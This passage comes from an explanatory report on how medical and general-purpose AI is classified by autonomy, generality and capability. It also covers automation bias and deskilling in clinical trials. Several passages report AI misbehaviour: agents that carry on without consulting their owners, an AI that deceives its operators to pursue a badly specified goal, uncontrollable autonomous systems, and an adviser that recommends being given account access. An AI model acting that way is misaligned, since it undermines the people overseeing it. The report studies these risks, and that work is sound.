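The older text, which the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) reproduces, classified the work a machine did for the physician. A machine that detected relevant data "without analysis" was assistive, and one that analysed or quantified data was augmentative. This distinction was bound to cause problems, because nearly all software analyses data. The AMA's example of an assistive service is an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram, which it could hardly do without analysis.

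The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (June 2026) reports that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret a result and when it could stand alone. The revision replaced analysis with a derived parameter as the test, and changed "machine" to "software output(s)" throughout. The class now depends on what the software produces and how doctors use it, regardless of its internal method, so a neural network and hand-written rules that produce the same risk index belong to the same class.

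For that reason, the AMA can classify AI services even though it declines to define AI. But it tells applicants to consult the appendix if their service uses AI, so someone still has to decide what counts as AI.

The revised boundary is clearer but still leaves some overlap. The AMA says that assistive output may include phrases such as "risk for", while augmentative output may include risk scores. *Appendix S from A to Z* points out that a report of a 23 per cent risk of heart failure could be either. The rule against mere adding does not help much, because software calculates many medical risk scores by multiplying each reading by a weight, adding the results and converting the total into a probability. A developer might therefore influence the class by rewording the report, which matters because only the augmentative label requires proof of clinical meaning.

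A service can move from one class to another. Code 0962T covers "assistive" analysis of heart sounds and an electrocardiogram to detect heart dysfunction. The AMA's *Proposed Panel Agenda* (2026) for the September meeting included an application to replace it with a permanent code for "augmentative" analysis of the same recordings for the same purpose. The developer may now have better evidence, or the output may have changed, but the short descriptions are not detailed enough to tell which.

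Use of the classification has grown quickly. The AMA had one AI-classified code in 2021 and has since accepted 43 for the code years 2021 to 2028. In May 2026, the AMA's panel accepted augmentative analyses of pancreatic, breast and prostate cancer tissue, but rejected an AI score for the risk of malignancy in medical images and an AI service for recognizing a type of heart attack.

The AMA presents the growth as evidence that the framework succeeded. The growth shows that developers want codes, but not that different people would put the same product in the same class. The AMA could test that with a survey like Aiken's.

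### Class and danger

None of the three tests measures how much harm a mistake would do. Colorectal cancer is the third most common cause of cancer death in the United States, according to The Hospitalist (2025). If polyp-highlighting software misses a growth, a doctor who has come to trust it may miss the growth too, and the patient could die. An autonomous program that diagnosed athlete's foot and recommended a cream would rarely cause such serious harm, yet a ranking by autonomy would treat it as the riskier of the two.

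Assistive software can also have large effects when it works as intended. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, summarizes a 2025 simulation by Halvorsen and colleagues of Europeans in their sixties who have one screening colonoscopy. With polyp detection software, the simulated share who developed colorectal cancer within ten years fell from 0.82 to 0.71 per cent, a difference small enough that the true effect could be zero. The share who needed follow-up colonoscopies rose from about 26 to 33 per cent. A tool in the least autonomous class could therefore lead to many more invasive examinations, apart from any loss of skill among the doctors who use it. An expert panel of the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against such software, and a separate panel for *The BMJ* recommended against it.

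The class still helps identify who might catch an error. When software alone interprets the retinal photographs, its mistakes go straight into the diagnosis, so researchers can learn most of what they need to know by comparing its readings with those of experts. When software highlights polyps, the results also depend on the doctor, who may ignore a correct alert or stop looking carefully where there is none. Researchers therefore have to compare doctors working with and without the software.

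Under a separate classification in American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices in three classes according to their risk and the controls needed to manage it. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only general controls, such as rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices pose a moderate risk and usually must also meet requirements specific to their type. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, pose the highest risk and generally need full approval before sale.

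The FDA authorized GI Genius and the eye-screening program through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. It put both in Class II, along with software that estimates FFR from CT scans, so one assistive, one augmentative and one autonomous service share a risk class. A hospital therefore needs the CPT label to tell whether a physician has to interpret the result, and the FDA class to judge how dangerous a wrong result would be.

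## How are general-purpose AI systems graded by autonomy and generality?

A billing code covers one service, so the AMA can classify medical software by what it produces. This is harder for general-purpose AI, because a single model might both summarize a contract and rewrite a company's website. Researchers have instead graded these systems by the AI's role in the work, the user's role, or whether the system needs permission to act. All of these scales measure autonomy, so generality has to be measured separately.

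### Grading by the AI's role

A team at Google DeepMind proposed one of the best-known scales in 2023 and published a revised version the next year. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, distinguish six levels of autonomy and give example risks for each. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks.)

| Level | Division of work | Example | Risks introduced |
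|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: tool | Person controls the task and AI automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Deskilling, disruption of established industries |
| 2: consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing documents | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
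| 4: expert | AI leads, and person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Widespread ennui, mass job loss, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: agent | AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

These risks are illustrations, since Morris and colleagues offer no measurements to show that radicalization begins at level 2 or ennui at level 4. A risk can also continue above the level where it first appears. Deskilling, for instance, would probably continue as the AI took over more of the work.

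Level 3 is unusual for an autonomy scale because its risks include parasocial relationships, which are one-sided emotional attachments like those of fans to celebrities. Its examples include talking to AI characters for entertainment. Few people are likely to form such attachments to a chess program, which is at the same level, so a regulator could not identify the products with this risk from the level alone.

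The scale does not imply that designers should aim for the highest level. Morris and colleagues emphasize that people may have good reasons to use no AI, such as learning, enjoyment or safety. For example, a learner driver might need an ordinary car long after self-driving cars become common.

When the scale appeared, its only level 5 example, the autonomous personal assistant, was marked "not yet unlocked". Companies now sell agents that do much of an assistant's work. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, sent email, ran commands on a computer and managed files without approval at each step.

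However, such agents may not meet the scale's own standard for level 5. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI does what people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. *Agents of Chaos* concluded that its agents could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. It therefore put them at level 2 on Mirsky's six-level scale, where level 3 requires an agent to notice such situations and hand over control. Companies can sell an autonomous assistant before it knows when to ask for help, though newer agents may do better than those in the study, which dates from February 2026.

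### Grading by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade agents by what the user still has to do. They apply their five levels to the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared, and change only the division of work between the user and the agent.

At level 1, the user is an *operator* and directs all the work. For example, the user decides to read reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarizes a report at the click of a button, and completes lines of code. It may offer help unprompted, but it acts only if the user accepts.

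At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. They work at the same time and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent cannot get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the work.

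At level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent again drafts a plan, but the user can only ask for changes, such as leaving out the data analysis until the research questions are settled. The agent then rewrites the plan. As it works, it asks the user which topics deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent and comment on its findings, but may be unable to edit them or take over.

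At level 4, the user is an *approver*. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, then chooses and analyses the data alone. It consults the user when it needs a password or reaches an action that the user said in advance would require approval. Before writing up the results, it proposes a casual report in bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas the level 3 agent might have asked what kind of report the user wanted.

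At level 5, the user is an *observer*. The agent resolves any obstacle on its own and delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read the agent's activity log and switch the agent off, but cannot give it instructions while it works.

The main difference between levels 2 and 3 is therefore whether the user can take over, which a buyer could check by trying the product. Feng and colleagues think the "copilot" metaphor, as in Microsoft Copilot, fits level 1 well. They put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at level 2, where they class the user as a collaborator rather than an operator.

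### Grading by permission to act

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) has a simpler scale, which it traces to aviation. It has four grades of *action autonomy*:

- *None*: the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it.
- *Low*: the system acts if a person agrees.
- *Medium*: the system acts unless a person vetoes the action.
- *High*: the system acts without human involvement.

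The upper three grades correspond to a person in, on and out of the loop. These grades don't measure how much of the work the AI does before it acts. Software that fills in one field of a form and software that writes a whole legal contract could both have low autonomy if both wait for approval.

The OECD's examples show how hard the scale is to apply to a general-purpose model. *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the OECD's launch presentation, gave the text-generating model GPT-3 low autonomy because a person has to act on the text. But under the framework's definitions, a system that cannot act on its output should have no action autonomy. The presentation warned that nearly all its answers for GPT-3 depended on the application. The OECD had also concluded from a survey that people classified systems more consistently when the application was more specific. A grade for "a language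 model" is therefore much less useful than a grade for a language model that drafts replies to tenants.

### One coding agent on three scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a programmer's own files. When the programmer asks it to fix a bug, it searches the code, plans a change, makes it and runs tests. The programmer can require approval for each change and command, or let the agent proceed without asking. Going by the definitions, the grades would be roughly as follows:

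| How the programmer uses the agent | AI's role (DeepMind) | User's role (Feng) | Action autonomy (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every change and command, and edits the code alongside it | 4: expert | 2: collaborator | Low |
| Leaves it to work, but requires approval for certain commands | 4: expert | 4: approver | Low for those commands, high for the rest |
| Leaves it running overnight with no approvals and only an off-switch | 4 or 5: expert or agent | 5: observer | High |

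The AI's role hardly changes, because the agent leads the work in every row, though it starts only when the programmer asks. That could be a reason to place it at level 2, where the DeepMind scale lists programming with a code-generating model. But in 2023 such a model usually supplied a few lines at a time, while the programmer designed and tested the program.

The scales differ most in the first row. The agent does nearly all the work but needs consent for every action, so it rates high on the AI's role and low on action autonomy. Both ratings are accurate, but the first is more useful to a manager who worries that programmers will lose their skills, and the second to one who worries about deleted files.

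None of the three grades measures how much harm deleting a file would do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five user roles and adds a separate scale for agency, meaning the reach of an agent's actions. It treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorizes it. Deleting the only copy of a customer database is irreversible whether or not the programmer approved it.

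### Does capability determine autonomy?

Morris and colleagues say that advances in capability "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice. The two positions overlap, however. Morris and colleagues also say that capability does not determine the level, and that designers and users may prefer a lower one than the AI could manage. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

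They differ more over weak systems. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with limited abilities can still work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. This is clearly true of software that sorts invoices by date. On longer tasks, however, mistakes accumulate. If each step succeeds or fails independently and nobody corrects a mistake, then

chance of finishing correctly = (reliability of each step)^(number of steps).

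*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of a 20-step task. If an agent is 97 per cent reliable at each step, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. Over 200 steps, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, but with 99.9 per cent reliability at each step it would be about 82 per cent. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that needs constant checking into one that can work alone most of the time.

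The formula is too pessimistic for real agents, which can notice and fix some of their own mistakes. But it shows how both sides can be right. Capability limits which levels of autonomy are useful, and the developer chooses among them. A developer can let an unreliable agent work alone on a long task, but the agent will probably fail.

Some levels also require an agent to recognize when it needs to consult its user. Ordinary software can make an agent ask before every command or never ask, but the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably recognize when to ask. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for levels 3 and 4. A developer who chooses one of these middle levels may therefore end up with an agent that is more autonomous than intended, because it carries on when it should have asked.

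The two properties are also hard to separate in a test. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without any help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent is at level 5. Otherwise, a user gives it approvals, then feedback, then closer assistance, until it reaches the threshold. The least user involvement it needs to reach the threshold determines its level.

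But this measures design and capability together. An agent would fail the first round if it had to stop for approval, but also if it never consulted anyone and was incompetent. The incompetent agent would then receive a lower grade for autonomy even though nobody had restricted it. Testers could avoid this by recording how often an agent stops for its user in normal operation, separately from how well it performs.

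*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead grades what an organization authorizes an agent to do. Its five levels run from "hands on", where a person starts each action and corrects any error directly, to "mind off", and it predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three. This makes it clear that the organization is responsible for the level it chooses. However, a rule that an agent may not send payments offers little protection if the agent still has the password to the bank account.

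### Grading by generality

Autonomy grades also give little information about what a system produces. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) objects to classifying government AI by its role in a decision, because a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. An official could check the score against past cases, but would need a different method to check the text. The paper instead proposes five technical classes: hand-coded rules, two kinds of narrower model, general-purpose systems and agentic systems.

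Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid by performance and generality. The rows compare a system's performance with people's, and the columns distinguish narrow systems, which do one task or a defined set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new skills.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
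| 1: emerging (at least equal to an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2: competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3: expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| 4: exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

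The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. To be rated Expert, for instance, a translation program would have to do at least as well as 90 per cent of people who know both languages. The grid does not measure autonomy. AlphaFold is in the highest row, but it only makes predictions, and scientists decide what to do with them.

A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on *most* tasks, so the rating depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 20th percentile on the other 40. It would be rated exceptional if the rule required 60 per cent of tasks, but only emerging if it required 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, but they do not set one or propose a list of tasks.

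The empty cells in the last column reflect the state of AI in 2023. Morris and colleagues put that year's chatbots in the emerging row partly because those systems were weak at mathematics, which has since become one of the strongest subjects for leading models. Current models would probably score much higher, but researchers would have to agree on the tasks before placing them in a row.

Morris and colleagues warn that two systems with the same rating may also differ in safety, depending on the order in which they gained their skills. A system that became excellent at chemical engineering before it was good at ethical reasoning could be more dangerous than one that developed in the opposite order.

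Better performance can reduce some risks while increasing others. Morris and colleagues expect a general system at the expert level to make fewer mistakes in its tasks than a weaker one, but to displace more workers. They think extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, are most likely to emerge at the two highest performance levels.

The two columns don't distinguish a spam filter from a self-driving car, since both are narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from 0 to 5 allows finer comparisons but relies more on the scorer's judgment.

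### Where autonomy, generality and capability meet

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that the worst dangers come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence (which this report calls capability). Aguirre interprets "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". A system with high levels of all three properties could replace people entirely and might be impossible to control.

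The argument is that generality, autonomy and high capability each add to the risk, so removing any one of them reduces it. Narrow AI may make surprising moves, but it stays within its task, as a chess program only plays chess. A general system is less predictable because its makers may not know everything it can do. Autonomy lets it act without a person checking each step. If it is also more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to understand its plans or stop them.

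Aguirre gives examples of systems that lack one or two of the properties:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Expert adviser that cannot act | Low | High | High |

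In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three and that AI's autonomy lagged behind the other two. Agents have since become much better at working alone on long tasks, so general-purpose systems are now closer to combining them.

He proposes different legal liability for different combinations of these properties. Developers of systems with all three would face *strict liability*, paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In some cases, executives would face personal criminal liability. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. They would then be liable only if they were at fault, as with many ordinary products. Limits on computing power would be a further safeguard.

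Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by doing without the full combination. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4, a general language model. Physicists and doctors could use narrow systems like it and make the decisions themselves. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and that this would be a real loss. But he argues that people could build more autonomous systems once they knew how to make them safe, whereas a mistake with an uncontrollable system might be permanent.

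This reasoning is strongest for loss of control. A system that cannot act, is weak, or knows only one subject seems unlikely to be able to seize power by itself. But other serious harms do not require autonomy, high capability and generality together. Aguirre acknowledges that an expert virology system might deserve strict regulation even if it were narrow and passive, since a person could use its advice to make a weapon. The essay's chapter on safer AI, *Engineering the future*, also warns of personalized persuasion and addictive content from systems outside the danger zone. A companion app with modest capability could qualify for lighter liability even if it left thousands of people unable to stop using it.

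The boundary is also unclear. Aguirre describes his categories as points on continuous spectra, but a court would need to know how much autonomy counts as high. A company could add one easy approval step and argue that its agent was no longer autonomous, even if nobody had time to read what they were approving.

Several limited systems may also form a more dangerous one. *Engineering the future* recommends building general and capable systems that people can monitor by combining components, none of which is close to AGI. This might make each part easier to inspect, but the OECD warns that composite systems are hard to anticipate and test, especially when they form a network that no single developer planned. If one company's adviser sends instructions to another company's agent, the pair might have all three properties even though neither product does alone.

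### Do tools turn into agents?

An older objection is that people will not leave AI passive, even if passive AI is safer. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. Gwern quotes his explanation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

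Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, and that a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. But if the two steps are easy to separate, they are probably also easy to join. Someone could connect the route planner to a self-driving car without improving the planner's calculations.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argues that competition will encourage people to do exactly that. The argument applies Amdahl's law, a rule about the slowest part of a process. If a person's review takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, then however fast the software becomes,

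maximum speed-up = 1 / *h*.

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even instant software can only double the speed. As the software gets faster, the person's share of the time grows. If software takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it, the check is 10 per cent of the total. If the software takes only nine seconds, the check is 87 per cent, and a company in a hurry has a much stronger reason to remove it.

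People may eventually make the results worse, too. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly selected from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a hospital or a court might keep a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

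Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments and data learns more efficiently than one that only receives them. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by only giving advice. Language models provide mixed evidence for the claim about learning. They acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which requires no action in the world. But Aguirre notes that they later improved greatly at reasoning with the help of more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. A company could train a model this way on mathematics problems and still sell it as a passive adviser, so the argument supports trial and error in training more than autonomy in the finished product.

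An AI used as a tool might recommend that it be used as an agent instead. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks an AI for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI itself. A shop owner who asked how to run an advertising campaign might therefore learn that the quickest way was to give the AI access to the shop's accounts. The AI could recommend this without any desire for power, simply because it was a good answer to the question. The owner could refuse, or could specify that the plan must not use the AI.

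The economic prediction has held up well. Early chatbots could only converse, and companies later gave similar models web browsers, files and the ability to run code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Aguirre largely agrees, and says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests limiting the system's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make it less useful.

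Aguirre's proposal does not rely on companies choosing tools voluntarily, so the objection does not defeat it. Strict liability is supposed to make agents expensive enough to offset their advantages. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters can slow the spread of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. The harder problem is that a developer may no longer control a system's class after selling it. A customer who connects a passive adviser to an email account and a payment card turns it into an agent, even though the model is exactly the one the developer showed to be safe.

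## What goes wrong when an AI system only assists or advises?

An adviser that nobody has connected to an email account or a payment card cannot act by itself, so it seems reasonable to treat it as low-risk. Whatever it gets wrong, a person still has to act on it. In rough terms,

chance of a mistaken action = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the person follows it anyway.

Using an AI adviser can make people more likely to act on its errors, because they may believe wrong advice, stop checking it, or lose the skill they would need to check it. The chance that an error is acted on is 1 for a fully autonomous system, and the common view that low autonomy means low risk assumes that this chance is close to zero when a person decides.

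### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. It can cause an error of commission, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because software recommended it, or an error of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a polyp because software did not highlight it.

Diagnostic software might wrongly suggest pneumonia before the doctor has formed an opinion. The suggestion fits the fever and the cough, so the doctor looks for other signs of pneumonia and finds some. A swollen leg, which could have pointed to a blood clot in the lung, now seems like a separate problem. The doctor comes to sincerely believe the diagnosis, so requiring a doctor's signature would not prevent the error.

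*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

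Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional, but about 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups used it. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

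However, the trial compared flawed advice with perfect advice, rather than with no advice. Physicians who caught every error would still have had less help than those who received six correct recommendations, so some of the 14-point difference may not be due to misplaced trust. The researchers also chose the error rate, so the result cannot show how often AI misleads physicians in practice. Every participant had taken the training, so it may have helped, but not enough to fully protect them from flawed advice.

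### Checking less

A person who knows that the software makes mistakes still has to decide whether to look for them. Checking takes time and effort, and it is worthwhile only if

chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking.

Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check an AI summary of a contract against the original. The check always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake takes ten hours to fix. If one summary in ten is wrong, checking saves an hour on average, so the lawyer checks. If only one in a hundred is wrong, checking saves six minutes on average, less than the check takes, so a busy lawyer stops checking. More wrong summaries therefore get through with the more accurate software, one in a hundred instead of none.

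That may be a sensible choice for a lawyer who bears all the consequences of a mistake, but often the client or the patient bears most of them. The lawyer also has to guess the error rate, and someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice if it rises.

Some evidence suggests that people look less carefully when they expect help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when software was also looking for polyps. In the other, doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected software support. The inequality would predict both results, but neither shows that the doctors were weighing up whether looking carefully was worth the effort.

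If people miss errors partly because checking takes effort, showing them where to check should help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians again had six cases and optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

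The trial tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the gain. Other models may also be better at spotting errors researchers planted than errors they would make themselves. A green light on a mistake that all the models share might make a physician even less likely to check it.

### When the pair does worse than its better member

Despite bad advice and poor checking, most people do better with AI than without it. It is less clear whether they do better than the AI would have done alone.

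Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone addressed both questions in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

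A person helped by an AI can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. For example, if a doctor alone is right in 75 cases out of 100 and an AI alone is right in 90, the doctor with the AI's help might be right in more than 75 but fewer than 90.

| Who is right alone | Cases | Right when the doctor decides with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 70 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 15 |
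| Only the doctor | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 88 |

The doctor improves from 75 to 88, but the AI would have scored 90. In general,

score of the pair = score of the AI + AI mistakes that the person corrects − correct AI answers that the person overrules.

Here the doctor corrects three mistakes and overrules five correct answers. When an AI is much stronger than the doctor, it makes few mistakes to correct and gives many correct answers that the doctor might overrule, so even a fairly discerning doctor can lower the score.

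In the 2024 results, strong people gained from listening to a weak AI, although by the same arithmetic they should often have lost. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at telling which advice to ignore. An AI can make that easier by showing more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The person and AI together beat either one alone more often when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

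People can trust an AI system's advice too little as well as too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians, chosen at random, had access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians with access evidently did not use much of the model's good advice.

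### What newer experiments changed

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older AI, such as image classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses it found were in decision tasks, while people and AI gained from creating content together. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall loss.

Newer experiments do not show the gap closing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The interval around that second figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the old estimate, so the gap has not clearly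 widened either.

In the update, pairs also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This makes sense because a person doing a separate part has fewer chances to overrule the AI's correct answers. But this compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

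Even a reliable average score is not enough to decide whether to remove the person, because it reflects little of how severe the mistakes are. A doctor who slightly lowers the average might still prevent a fatal overdose. A hospital also has to know beforehand whether the doctor or the AI is better at a given task. Researchers can identify the better one after an experiment, but this slightly overstates the winner's performance when the two are close.

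### Do experienced people lose skills?

*Deskilling* is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the work. People may not notice the loss until the system is absent or wrong, because the results look good until then.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without the software because it was turned off on some days for a separate trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared those unassisted colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first hundred colonoscopies at each clinic after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

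The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it. The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

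The trial randomly chose which days used AI, but the comparison between the periods before and after the clinics started using AI was not randomized. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies they performed nearly doubled, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which would happen if some of those rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

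In the Polish study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was better than their unassisted rate at the time but no better than their rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse. The Polish figures do not establish that AI led to more cancers being found. One expert told the Science Media Centre that some people might not care about lost skill if it did.

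A Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

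The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors may have been making less effort rather than losing an ability.

But the Norwegian study was not randomized either. Its less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. A flat result could therefore mean that they missed some learning, but the study had no comparison group that trained without the software. Some of these doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

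*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One study is enough to justify a randomized trial, but not to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Do learners fail to gain skills?

The evidence about learners is much stronger, because researchers can randomly give some of them AI and test everyone without it soon afterwards. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without laptops or notes. The practice differed between classes:

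- Some classes had only their books and notes.
- Some had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4.
- Some had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Its instructions were to give hints and not answers.

| Practice with | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
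| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

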